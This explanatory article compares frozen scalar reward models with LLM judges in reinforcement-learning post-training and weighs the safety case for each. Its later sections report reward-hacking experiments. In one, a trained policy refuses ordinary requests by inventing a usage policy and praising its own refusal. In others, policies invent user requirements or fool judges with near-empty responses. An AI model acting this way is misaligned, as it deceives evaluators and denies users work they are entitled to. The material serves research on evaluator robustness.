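# Frozen reward models and live LLM judges: which safety properties each one offers

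## How a language model is trained on scores from another model

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it in a phase called post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response gets a score, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make the kinds of response that scored well more likely. A short program can score arithmetic or code that has to pass tests, but no such program exists for medical advice or short stories, and people read far too slowly to score every response a model writes in training. So developers use a second model to do the scoring.

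The language model being trained is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever turns a situation into an action. The model that supplies the scores is the *evaluator*, and it comes in two main designs. A *scalar reward model* is a network, trained on comparisons between responses, that maps a prompt and a response to one number. An *LLM judge* is a language model that follows written instructions to grade a response, sometimes reasoning in writing before it gives a verdict.

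Several developers have moved from scalar reward models towards LLM judges. One argument is that this move loses some safety, because researchers can study the internals of a reward model with fixed weights, the model stays the same throughout training, and testers can attack it before anyone relies on it. How far these claims are true, and how far they apply only to reward models, depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

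### One training update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the method used to train several of the large open-weight models of 2026. For each update, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The responses differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes a main training stage with 256 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt, which means 4,096 responses must be scored for each update to the weights.

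The evaluator returns one number for each response, the reward. The training program compares that reward with the others for the same prompt and computes an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the responses to that prompt, and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used groups of eight and scores from 0 to 9. If the rewards in one such group were 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 2, so the advantages would be −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, +1 and +2.

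A response is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the policy assigned each token a probability when generating it. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to raise those probabilities where the advantage is positive and lower them where it is negative, more strongly the larger the advantage. All tokens in a response share its advantage, so the update reinforces every part of the response with the 9, including its weak sentences. A cap keeps each step small. With the settings in *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, a token in a good response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 28 per cent. The program then draws new prompts and repeats the cycle for hundreds or thousands of updates.

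Advantages depend only on the differences between rewards within a group. Adding ten points to all eight rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, and if all eight responses get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the rewards nearly agree. If seven responses get a 5 and one gets a 6, the response with the 6 has an advantage of about 2.65, more than the response with the 9 had in the more varied group. This pushes the policy strongly toward that response, even though the one-point difference may be an accident of the evaluator. Some recent training runs subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) and the agent training of *GLM-5*.

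The evaluator contributes only $r_i$ to this formula, one number for each response. This is true of both a scalar reward model, which writes no reasoning, and a judge, which may write a page of it.

### Building a scalar reward model

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is often easier and more reliable than giving each response a number. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component, a "reward head", that outputs a score where the original model would output its next word. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) classes such networks as discriminative reward models, as opposed to generative ones, which produce text.

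To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first response:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

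$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the half-trained network gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. From the gap of 0.8, the formula gives a 69 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap with a correction more than twice as strong. If further training on similar pairs widens the gap to 2.0, the predicted chance rises to 88 per cent and the loss for a choice of A falls to 0.13.

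Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same probabilities and the same loss. The absolute level of a reward model's score therefore has no meaning, and a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 5 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and the resulting model as a proxy rather than a measuring instrument. The arbitrary level of the scores hardly matters for GRPO, because the advantage formula removes it.

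Nobody writes down what makes a response good, so the reward model has to infer it from the comparisons, and it can also learn whatever else happened to correlate with the annotators' choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that OpenAI's reward models are trained on millions of human judgments and can absorb labelling artefacts and unintended biases from such data. Once the reward model is trained, the developer can leave it unchanged throughout the policy's training. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also describes an iterative version, in which people compare responses from the updated policy and the developer refines the reward model on the new comparisons.

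### How an LLM judge arrives at a score

A judge needs a prompt but no training of its own, although it may have had some. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) built their prompt from an introduction describing the task, optional worked examples, the text and the two candidate responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They measured the language model's preference by the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. In a variant, the model first wrote out its reasons, and the researchers added those to the prompt before asking for the verdict. This consistently brought the verdicts closer to people's. The order of the candidates could sway the result, particularly with smaller models, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

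A judge can also grade one response alone. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of using only the most likely one. If the judge gives a 10 per cent probability to a rating of 6, 50 per cent to 7 and 40 per cent to 8, the score is 0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3. Converting the 1-to-10 scale to one from −1 to 1 makes this a reward of 0.4.

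Most recent work gives the judge a *rubric*, a set of written criteria to grade by. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define it as a structured set of criteria that spells out what good and bad performance look like on several dimensions; it may apply to every prompt or to just one. Typically the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion and a formula combines the answers. The version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is

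$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for things a response should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Imagine a user who reports chest pain after exercise. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to advising urgent medical care, 3 to listing the warning signs of a heart attack, and −2 to offering a firm diagnosis. A response that advises urgent care, leaves out the warning signs and offers no diagnosis earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An empty response would still earn 0.2, for the diagnosis it does not contain. The alternative, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation, is to hand the judge the full rubric and let it produce one overall score, in which case the weighing happens inside the judge and no formula records it.

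A developer can use a judge in two ways. The first is to have the judge compare many response pairs, train a scalar reward model on its verdicts, and use that model to score the policy. Lee and colleagues did this with a large judge and a much smaller reward model, and describe it as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another. The reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the target is the judge's probability for each response instead of a single winner. If the judge favours A by 60 to 40, training moves the gap between the two scores towards 0.41, where the formula gives A a 60 per cent probability of being preferred.

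The second way is to skip the reward model and have the judge score each response as the policy writes it. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), and in their tests it matched or beat the distilled version. They tried it to avoid what they call staleness. A reward model usually learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy changes and its responses look less like those examples. With the first approach, the remedy is to train a new reward model now and then on the policy's latest responses, which takes time. An off-the-shelf judge was never trained on the early responses, so it doesn't become stale in this way, though it isn't guaranteed to grade unfamiliar responses well.

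### Proxy reward, reward hacking and the KL penalty

Any evaluator's score is a stand-in for a better measure of quality. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *gold reward* is the better measure, such as the considered opinion of a careful expert, which is impractical to collect thousands of times per update. Experimenters who want to track both at once use a stronger model as the gold standard. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It labelled the data on which they trained smaller judges, those judges supplied the rewards, and gpt-oss-120b then graded the finished policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

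*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its proxy reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors while the gold reward stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues saw this with judges that scored without reasoning first. The related term *over-optimisation* means training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward.

Suppose that the response scored 9 in the group of eight is actually poor. It opens with a confident statement that it meets every requirement, which inflated the judge's score from the 3 that a careful reader would have given. With the right score, its advantage would have been −0.90. The error raises it to +2 and cuts the advantage of the response with the 7, the best of the group, from 1.98 to 1. After the update, responses that open with such a statement are slightly more common. More of them appear in the next groups, they score well again, and the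 policy shifts further. The push fades only when every response in a group contains such a statement, because the statement then no longer raises any response's score relative to the others. This can happen without the policy planning anything. An evaluator's average error rate on ordinary responses is a poor guide to its behaviour in training, because training keeps producing more of whatever the evaluator overrates.

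The traditional restraint is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises the reward minus a charge for distance from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier a response is under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. A response that the policy is 20 times as likely to write contributes log 20, or about 3. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward, which would cancel a good part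 of the 0.7 in the chest-pain example. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gives a $\beta$ of 0.001 for its final stage, which would reduce the penalty to 0.003.

Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *SWE-Critix* (2026), on training models to check the work of coding agents, keeps it so that the trained model does not stray too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because the penalty had not improved their results, and the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs had no KL term either. The penalty depends on how far the model has moved, not on the quality of its output, so it slows real improvements as much as tricks that raise the score. But without it, the policy has one less constraint keeping it near familiar text, and more depends on how the evaluator scores unfamiliar text.

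### Which evaluators developers use in 2026

Developers first consider whether a program can check the answer. If one can, they mostly use it, and the disagreement over reward models and judges hardly arises. For other tasks, developers share no common method, as the reports on four large models of 2026 show. Three have already come up, and the fourth is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

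| Report | Tasks with checkable answers | Tasks without |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Tests for software fixes | A generative reward model trained on human preferences; a fixed rubric for complex instructions |
| *GLM-5* | Judge models or evaluation systems chosen by subject, with pass-or-fail rewards | A blend of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rule-based checkers for logic, code and instructions; model-based verifiers for science and mathematics | A generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference; a rubric judge for research reports |
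| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rule-based verifiers and test cases | The policy itself, grading by rubric |

A *generative reward model* is a language model with extra training in grading that gives its grades by producing text. This report classes it as an LLM judge, but it can closely resemble a scalar reward model. The one in *Nemotron 3 Super* started as a general reasoning model with 235 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons, the same sort of data used to train a scalar reward model. The one in Step 3.5 Flash is trained with a loss similar to the scalar model's, and a Bradley-Terry formula is used to convert its confidence that a response beats the reference into a reward.

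Developers give similar reasons for preferring judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller NVIDIA model, cites research in which generative reward models generalised better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones and so reduced the risk of reward hacking. GLM-5's developers agree that outcome reward models, which score a finished response, are easier to hack than generative ones, but they still use them because their scores vary less and they make training more efficient. DeepSeek went furthest, according to its report, by giving up scalar reward models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify and training a single network both to respond and to judge, so that the evaluator changes along with the policy.

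Rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to fields that have no answer key, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the model that applies them. Running that model can also take a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues needed four machines with eight graphics processors each to train a policy, and four more of the same kind just to run the reasoning judge. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for training AI agents, lists computing such rewards among the main bottlenecks. Smaller teams can avoid running a judge themselves by sending responses to a commercial model. In *Rubricon* (2026), a project on writing rubrics automatically, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not release, scored a nine-billion-parameter policy's responses to health questions during training.

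A developer who replaces a trained reward model with a queried judge, as DeepSeek did, still updates the policy with the same arithmetic. But the developer gives up a network that had a single task, had finished training, and that anyone with the file could have examined before the policy produced its first response. What safety properties, if any, does the developer lose with it?

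## What "frozen", "separate" and "live" mean

An evaluator can be both frozen and live, although frozen reward models are usually contrasted with live judges. An evaluator is frozen if it does not change, and live if it scores responses while the policy trains. A scalar reward model is live in this sense too, because the responses it scores do not exist until the policy writes them. People who prefer the reward model often have other properties in mind as well, such as the developer having the model file or the evaluator being a different network from the policy. Five properties cover most of what they mean.

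An evaluator has *fixed weights* if the numbers inside the network stay the same from testing to the end of training. It has a *fixed prompt and settings* if everything else that shapes a score also stays the same, such as the grading instructions, the rubric and how randomly the judge chooses its words. An evaluator is frozen only if it has both, and a developer can change either one without the other. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, changed each one separately. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write short stories and used the same model as the judge. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert who corrects the judge. In some runs they rewrote the judge's grading prompt using the expert's comments and left its weights alone. In others they retrained the weights on the expert's gradings.

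*Held weights* are weights that the developer has on its own machines and can open, copy and keep. *Separate weights* are weights that the evaluator does not share with the policy, so updating the policy does not change the evaluator. Separate weights may still have a common origin. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, started with two identical copies of a chemistry language model, trained one, and kept the other fixed to supply the rewards.

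The remaining property is a *deterministic number*, meaning that the same response always gets the same single score. A scalar reward model has this by design, apart from tiny rounding differences, but a judge that picks its words partly at random does not. When Ye and Benton had Opus 4.1 repeat the same grading task, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. A developer can reduce this variation by averaging several gradings. Ye and Benton collected six per story from their Qwen judge, and the mean of six independent gradings varies about 2.4 times less than a single grading. A developer can also switch the randomness off, or read the score from the judge's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did.

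Kong and colleagues got a deterministic number with no reward model and no written verdict. Suppose the policy has to propose starting chemicals for a given molecule. The fixed copy receives the proposal, along with a prompt for the reverse task of predicting what those chemicals produce, and the training program reads off how probable the copy finds the original molecule:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y,\, t_g)$$

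Here $x$ is the original molecule, written as $L$ tokens, $y$ is the policy's proposal, $t_g$ is the prompt for the reverse task, and $\phi$ stands for the fixed weights. One pass through the network gives the score, and the researchers add a bonus for correct format.

### Six evaluators compared

| Evaluator | Fixed weights | Fixed prompt and settings | Held weights | Separate weights | Deterministic number |
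|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic scalar reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pinned open-weight judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If sampling is off |
| Hosted judge behind a version alias | Until the alias moves | Prompt yes, provider's settings no | No | Yes | Not assured |
| Judge whose rubric changes during training | Yes | No | Yes | Judge yes, rubric writer not always | If sampling is off, for a given rubric |
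| Policy that grades itself | No | Possible | Yes | No | If sampling is off, until the next update |
| Reward model retrained between rounds | Within a round | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within a round |

The first two rows differ only in the last column, and a setting can remove that difference. Pinned judges are also common in research. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes training two small policies with either gpt-oss-20b or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) uses Qwen3-32B as the judge and prints its prompts, so anyone can download the same weights and rebuild the evaluator. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, also prints its judge prompt, which calls for a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. Such a judge is as frozen as any reward model, as long as the developer doesn't change it.

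A *version alias* is a name that a provider points at whichever model is current. The French company Mistral warns in its *Model lifecycle policy* that its aliases switch to newer models automatically and may expose users to silent updates. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases or updates of the model behind the alias "chat-latest" on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A training run that used this alias from 6 May to 7 August could have drawn its rewards from four different models. OpenAI recommends named models for production use, and naming an exact version solves most of the problem. But according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this fixes only the model itself. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can still change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Providers also retire hosted models. Mistral gives six months' notice for its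 stable models, after which requests fail and nobody can repeat tests that used them.

Calling a judge "frozen" can mislead when its rubric changes. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call their judge frozen, and its weights do stay fixed, but the policy writes the rubrics. The same model alternates between answering prompts and writing the criteria for grading the answers. When the responses in a group differ but their rewards hardly do, the program stores two of the responses. It later trains the rubric writer on such pairs, rewarding criteria that push the judge's two scores further apart, so that fewer groups end up with equal rewards. In an earlier scheme that switched between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule, the researchers found that the share of groups with equal rewards rose from 29 per cent at step 800 to 44 per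 cent at step 1,000.

Developers can also change a rubric for safety reasons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, gives the example of DR Tulu, a project whose developers kept adding negative rules during training to penalise the reward hacking they detected.

When a policy grades itself, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, every update to the policy also changes the grader. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. In a variant from *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the model as it was before training writes a rubric from a user's feedback on one attempt, then uses it to grade further attempts by the trained model. The policy is still graded by an earlier version of itself,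 but updates no longer change the grader.

A reward model that is retrained periodically is frozen only within each round. In the runs where Ye and Benton retrained their evaluator, they did so every few hundred updates. Tests run before the first round don't cover the evaluator used in the second, because its weights have changed.

### The safety argument, premise by premise

The case for the frozen reward model comes down to four premises:

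1. The evaluator that testers examined is the one that training uses.
2. Testers can query it and open it without limit.
3. Their tests cover the responses that the policy will come to write.
4. A live judge fails at least one of these conditions.

If all four hold, a reward model offers an assurance that a live judge cannot. The core of the argument comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind research agenda. It argues that learning the objective separately from the behaviour splits the problem of trust in two, so developers who understand the reward model know what the agent is trying to achieve. The reward model should also be easier to interpret and debug than the policy, if judging outcomes is easier than producing them.

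Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, consider a reward model simpler to attack in testing than a chatbot, because it outputs a score rather than a reply that someone has to interpret. Testers can compare the scores of harmful and neutral passages, and look for strings with unexpectedly high scores that a policy might later exploit. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert adds that a reward model needs no prompting and that researchers can query it on any text they make up.

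Premise 1 depends on fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed settings. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to want this, showing that an agent which learns its reward function while maximising it can gain by steering what it learns. A pinned judge meets the premise as fully as a reward model does. A developer using a hosted judge has to trust the provider that nothing has changed, whereas a developer who holds the weights can compare the file in use with the one testers examined. Random sampling weakens the premise a little. If a judge rejects a certain bad response nine times out of ten, a tester who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong, while training may present similar responses thousands of times.

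Premise 2 combines querying an evaluator, which requires a working interface, with inspecting its internals, which requires the weights. Neither requires the evaluator to stay the same. The developer has both kinds of access to a reward model and to a pinned judge, but outsiders may have neither. Lambert and colleagues point out that researchers can find attacks on a closed chatbot by using it but can't do this with a private reward model, even though the company may reuse that model to train its next product. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to let researchers query theirs. A hosted judge with a published prompt is therefore easier for an outsider to attack than a frozen reward model that only its developer can reach.

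An auditor who has a reward model's weights may still not understand them. The LessWrong post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* looks at ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labelled components such as helpfulness and safety. The labels help an auditor only if the component marked "safety" measures safety.

Scalar output matters mainly to premise 2, where it is a convenience. A judge used in training also produces a number, so testers can compare its scores in the same way, although each query takes more compute if the judge reasons first. Lambert's stated worry about judges without a scalar output was performance, since finer gradations give the policy more to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* illustrates the problem with a group of eight responses that score 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties. Such ties slow learning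 but don't make the evaluator harder to test. Lambert also expected generative reward models to become just as good or better in the long run.

None of the five properties guarantees premise 3, that the tests cover what the policy will write. That depends on the tests and on how training changes the policy. *EvoRS* (2026), on reward systems that change during training, concludes from earlier studies that developers must check an evaluator on responses produced during optimisation as well as on a fixed test set. The DeepMind agenda disputes the value of freezing for this reason. It reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari video game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the game plummeted, and without fresh feedback nobody could close the loophole. *A Survey of Reinforcement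 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites further work in which reward models trained alongside one policy could fail with a new one. Good coverage for one policy therefore does not guarantee good coverage for the next, even if the evaluator is unchanged. The agenda's remedy is to keep updating the reward model on feedback about the agent's current behaviour, which repairs premise 3 but gives up premise 1.

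Premise 4 is true of some judges. A hosted judge behind an alias fails premise 1, and testers cannot inspect it. Premise 1 also fails for a judge whose rubric changes and for a policy that grades itself. However, a scalar reward model that the developer retrains between rounds fails it too, while a pinned judge satisfies it. Separate weights matter to the argument only because a grader that shares weights with the policy cannot stay fixed. If the developer freezes a copy of the policy to do the grading, premise 1 holds again, and any remaining objection needs another basis, such as blind spots that the copy and the policy may share.

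Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about judges. Premises 1 and 2 hold for both a scalar reward model and a pinned judge, and premise 3 holds for neither, so a developer's choice between them depends on how soon and how badly a policy learns to exploit each one.

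## Whether fixed reward models are exploited less than judges

In experiments, policies have learned to exploit both scalar reward models and LLM judges, even when the evaluator's weights stayed fixed. Most of these experiments test only one of the two designs, and they define the gold reward differently. They are therefore better evidence of what makes an evaluator easy to exploit than of which design resists exploitation longer.

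### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score as the gold reward. The small models had all five properties of a classic frozen reward model, including fixed weights and a deterministic numerical output.

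The simplest way to put pressure on a reward model is *best-of-n selection*. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. No weights change, but the chosen responses drift further from the policy's typical ones as $n$ grows. Gao and colleagues measured this drift by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold reward follows

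$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

with the original policy's reward set to zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold reward climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold reward is 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, falls back to 0.75 at $d = 3$ and reaches zero at $d = 4$, where selection yields no net improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses and the return to zero to picking the best of about 24 million. The reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when the peak has passed. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. At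 $n = 60{,}000$, the gold reward in this example would be 0.66.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a different formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The logarithm grows slowly, so the policy has to move much further before the gold reward starts to fall. With the same two coefficients, the gold reward would peak at a $d$ of about 20. The real coefficients differ between the two methods, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

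An imperfect proxy reward does not have to make the gold reward fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus random noise, selection would partly favour lucky noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. With noise of half the gold reward's variance, for example, about two thirds of each extra point of proxy reward would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Fixing the reward model's weights does not prevent this, because training still changes the policy's responses.

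Larger reward models and more training comparisons offered some protection against over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered little, as a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the original policy, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

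*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve without any reward model. It studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs without a scalar reward model, and there was little reason to expect judges to be exempt. Gao and colleagues also thought their laws might break down once policies could actively manipulate an evaluator, which they considered their own models too weak to do.

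### Judges that score directly and judges that reason first

Liu and colleagues applied the same design to judges, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its grades, which ran from 0 to 9. Some models learned to give a score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They then trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, using a reward of $1 - (\hat{s} - s)^2/81$, where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the gold score, so a judge that was three points off received 0.89.

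The researchers finished training both kinds of judge before training any policy and kept the judges fixed after that, so changes in the judges during the run can't explain the results.

They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 updates. Most policies trained with a direct-scoring judge eventually earned the top score of 9 from that judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy ended up severely hacking its judge, even the 14-billion-parameter one. Neither a KL penalty nor a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt prevented this, although the rubrics brought the judge's scores slightly closer to the gold scores.

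A direct-scoring judge of this kind is close to a scalar reward model. It reads the response once, and Liu and colleagues averaged its ten possible scores, weighted by probability, into a single number. However, these judges learned from grades, while a classic Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons, and the researchers did not test one.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges again came close to the top score from their own judge, but this time their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, which made the reasoning judges seem far better at first. These scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then rose sharply. The researchers found from its output that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. Asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success,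 it replied that it could not write essays. All of the more than 100 responses the researchers checked followed this strategy.

The researchers had already included rules against manipulative responses in gpt-oss-120b's prompt after seeing such responses in a preliminary study. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular deception, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the responses high scores.

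The trick also worked on a different judge. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4), but only 39.1 per cent on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, with 8 billion parameters, was trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8. It reached these scores by making up extra requirements, attributing them to the user and then meeting them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as real.

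Reward hacking usually produces a widening gap between proxy and gold reward, but no such gap appeared in these runs because the same deception also worked on the gold standard. This may be partly because the judges learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and picked up its weaknesses, so that an attack on one also worked on the other. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning to copy, the policies hacked those judges and still got low gold scores. But imitation cannot be the full explanation, since the deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges.

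The judges' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of these results. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the direct-scoring judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8, but gold scores fell when policies trained against it. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached only 85.9, yet it led to rising gold scores. Longer reasoning seemed to help. Policies hacked judges more severely when the judges reasoned for about 43 tokens than when they reasoned for about 200, and the best gold scores came with judges that used nearly 1,000. But those best scores came from deception, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from safer judges and how much from policies finding more convincing tricks.

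### Exploits in other judges

Some judges accept responses with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was right. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and by the end it was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

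The researchers then tried ten near-empty responses, such as punctuation marks and stock openings, on a range of judges. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the judges wrongly accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 15.7% |
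| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned to check answers | 0.1% | 0.5% |

All of these are LLM judges, but their false-positive rates range from almost zero to two thirds. Access to the weights made no visible difference to the rates. The two worst judges are open-weight models that anyone can download and pin, while GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are hosted. Training mattered much more. Zhao and colleagues brought the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct close to zero by fine-tuning it on examples of empty openings, although on a second set of questions the fine-tuned version's rate reached 11.5 per cent for one of the responses. Any developer who holds a judge's weights can fine-tune it this way before training. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current judges.

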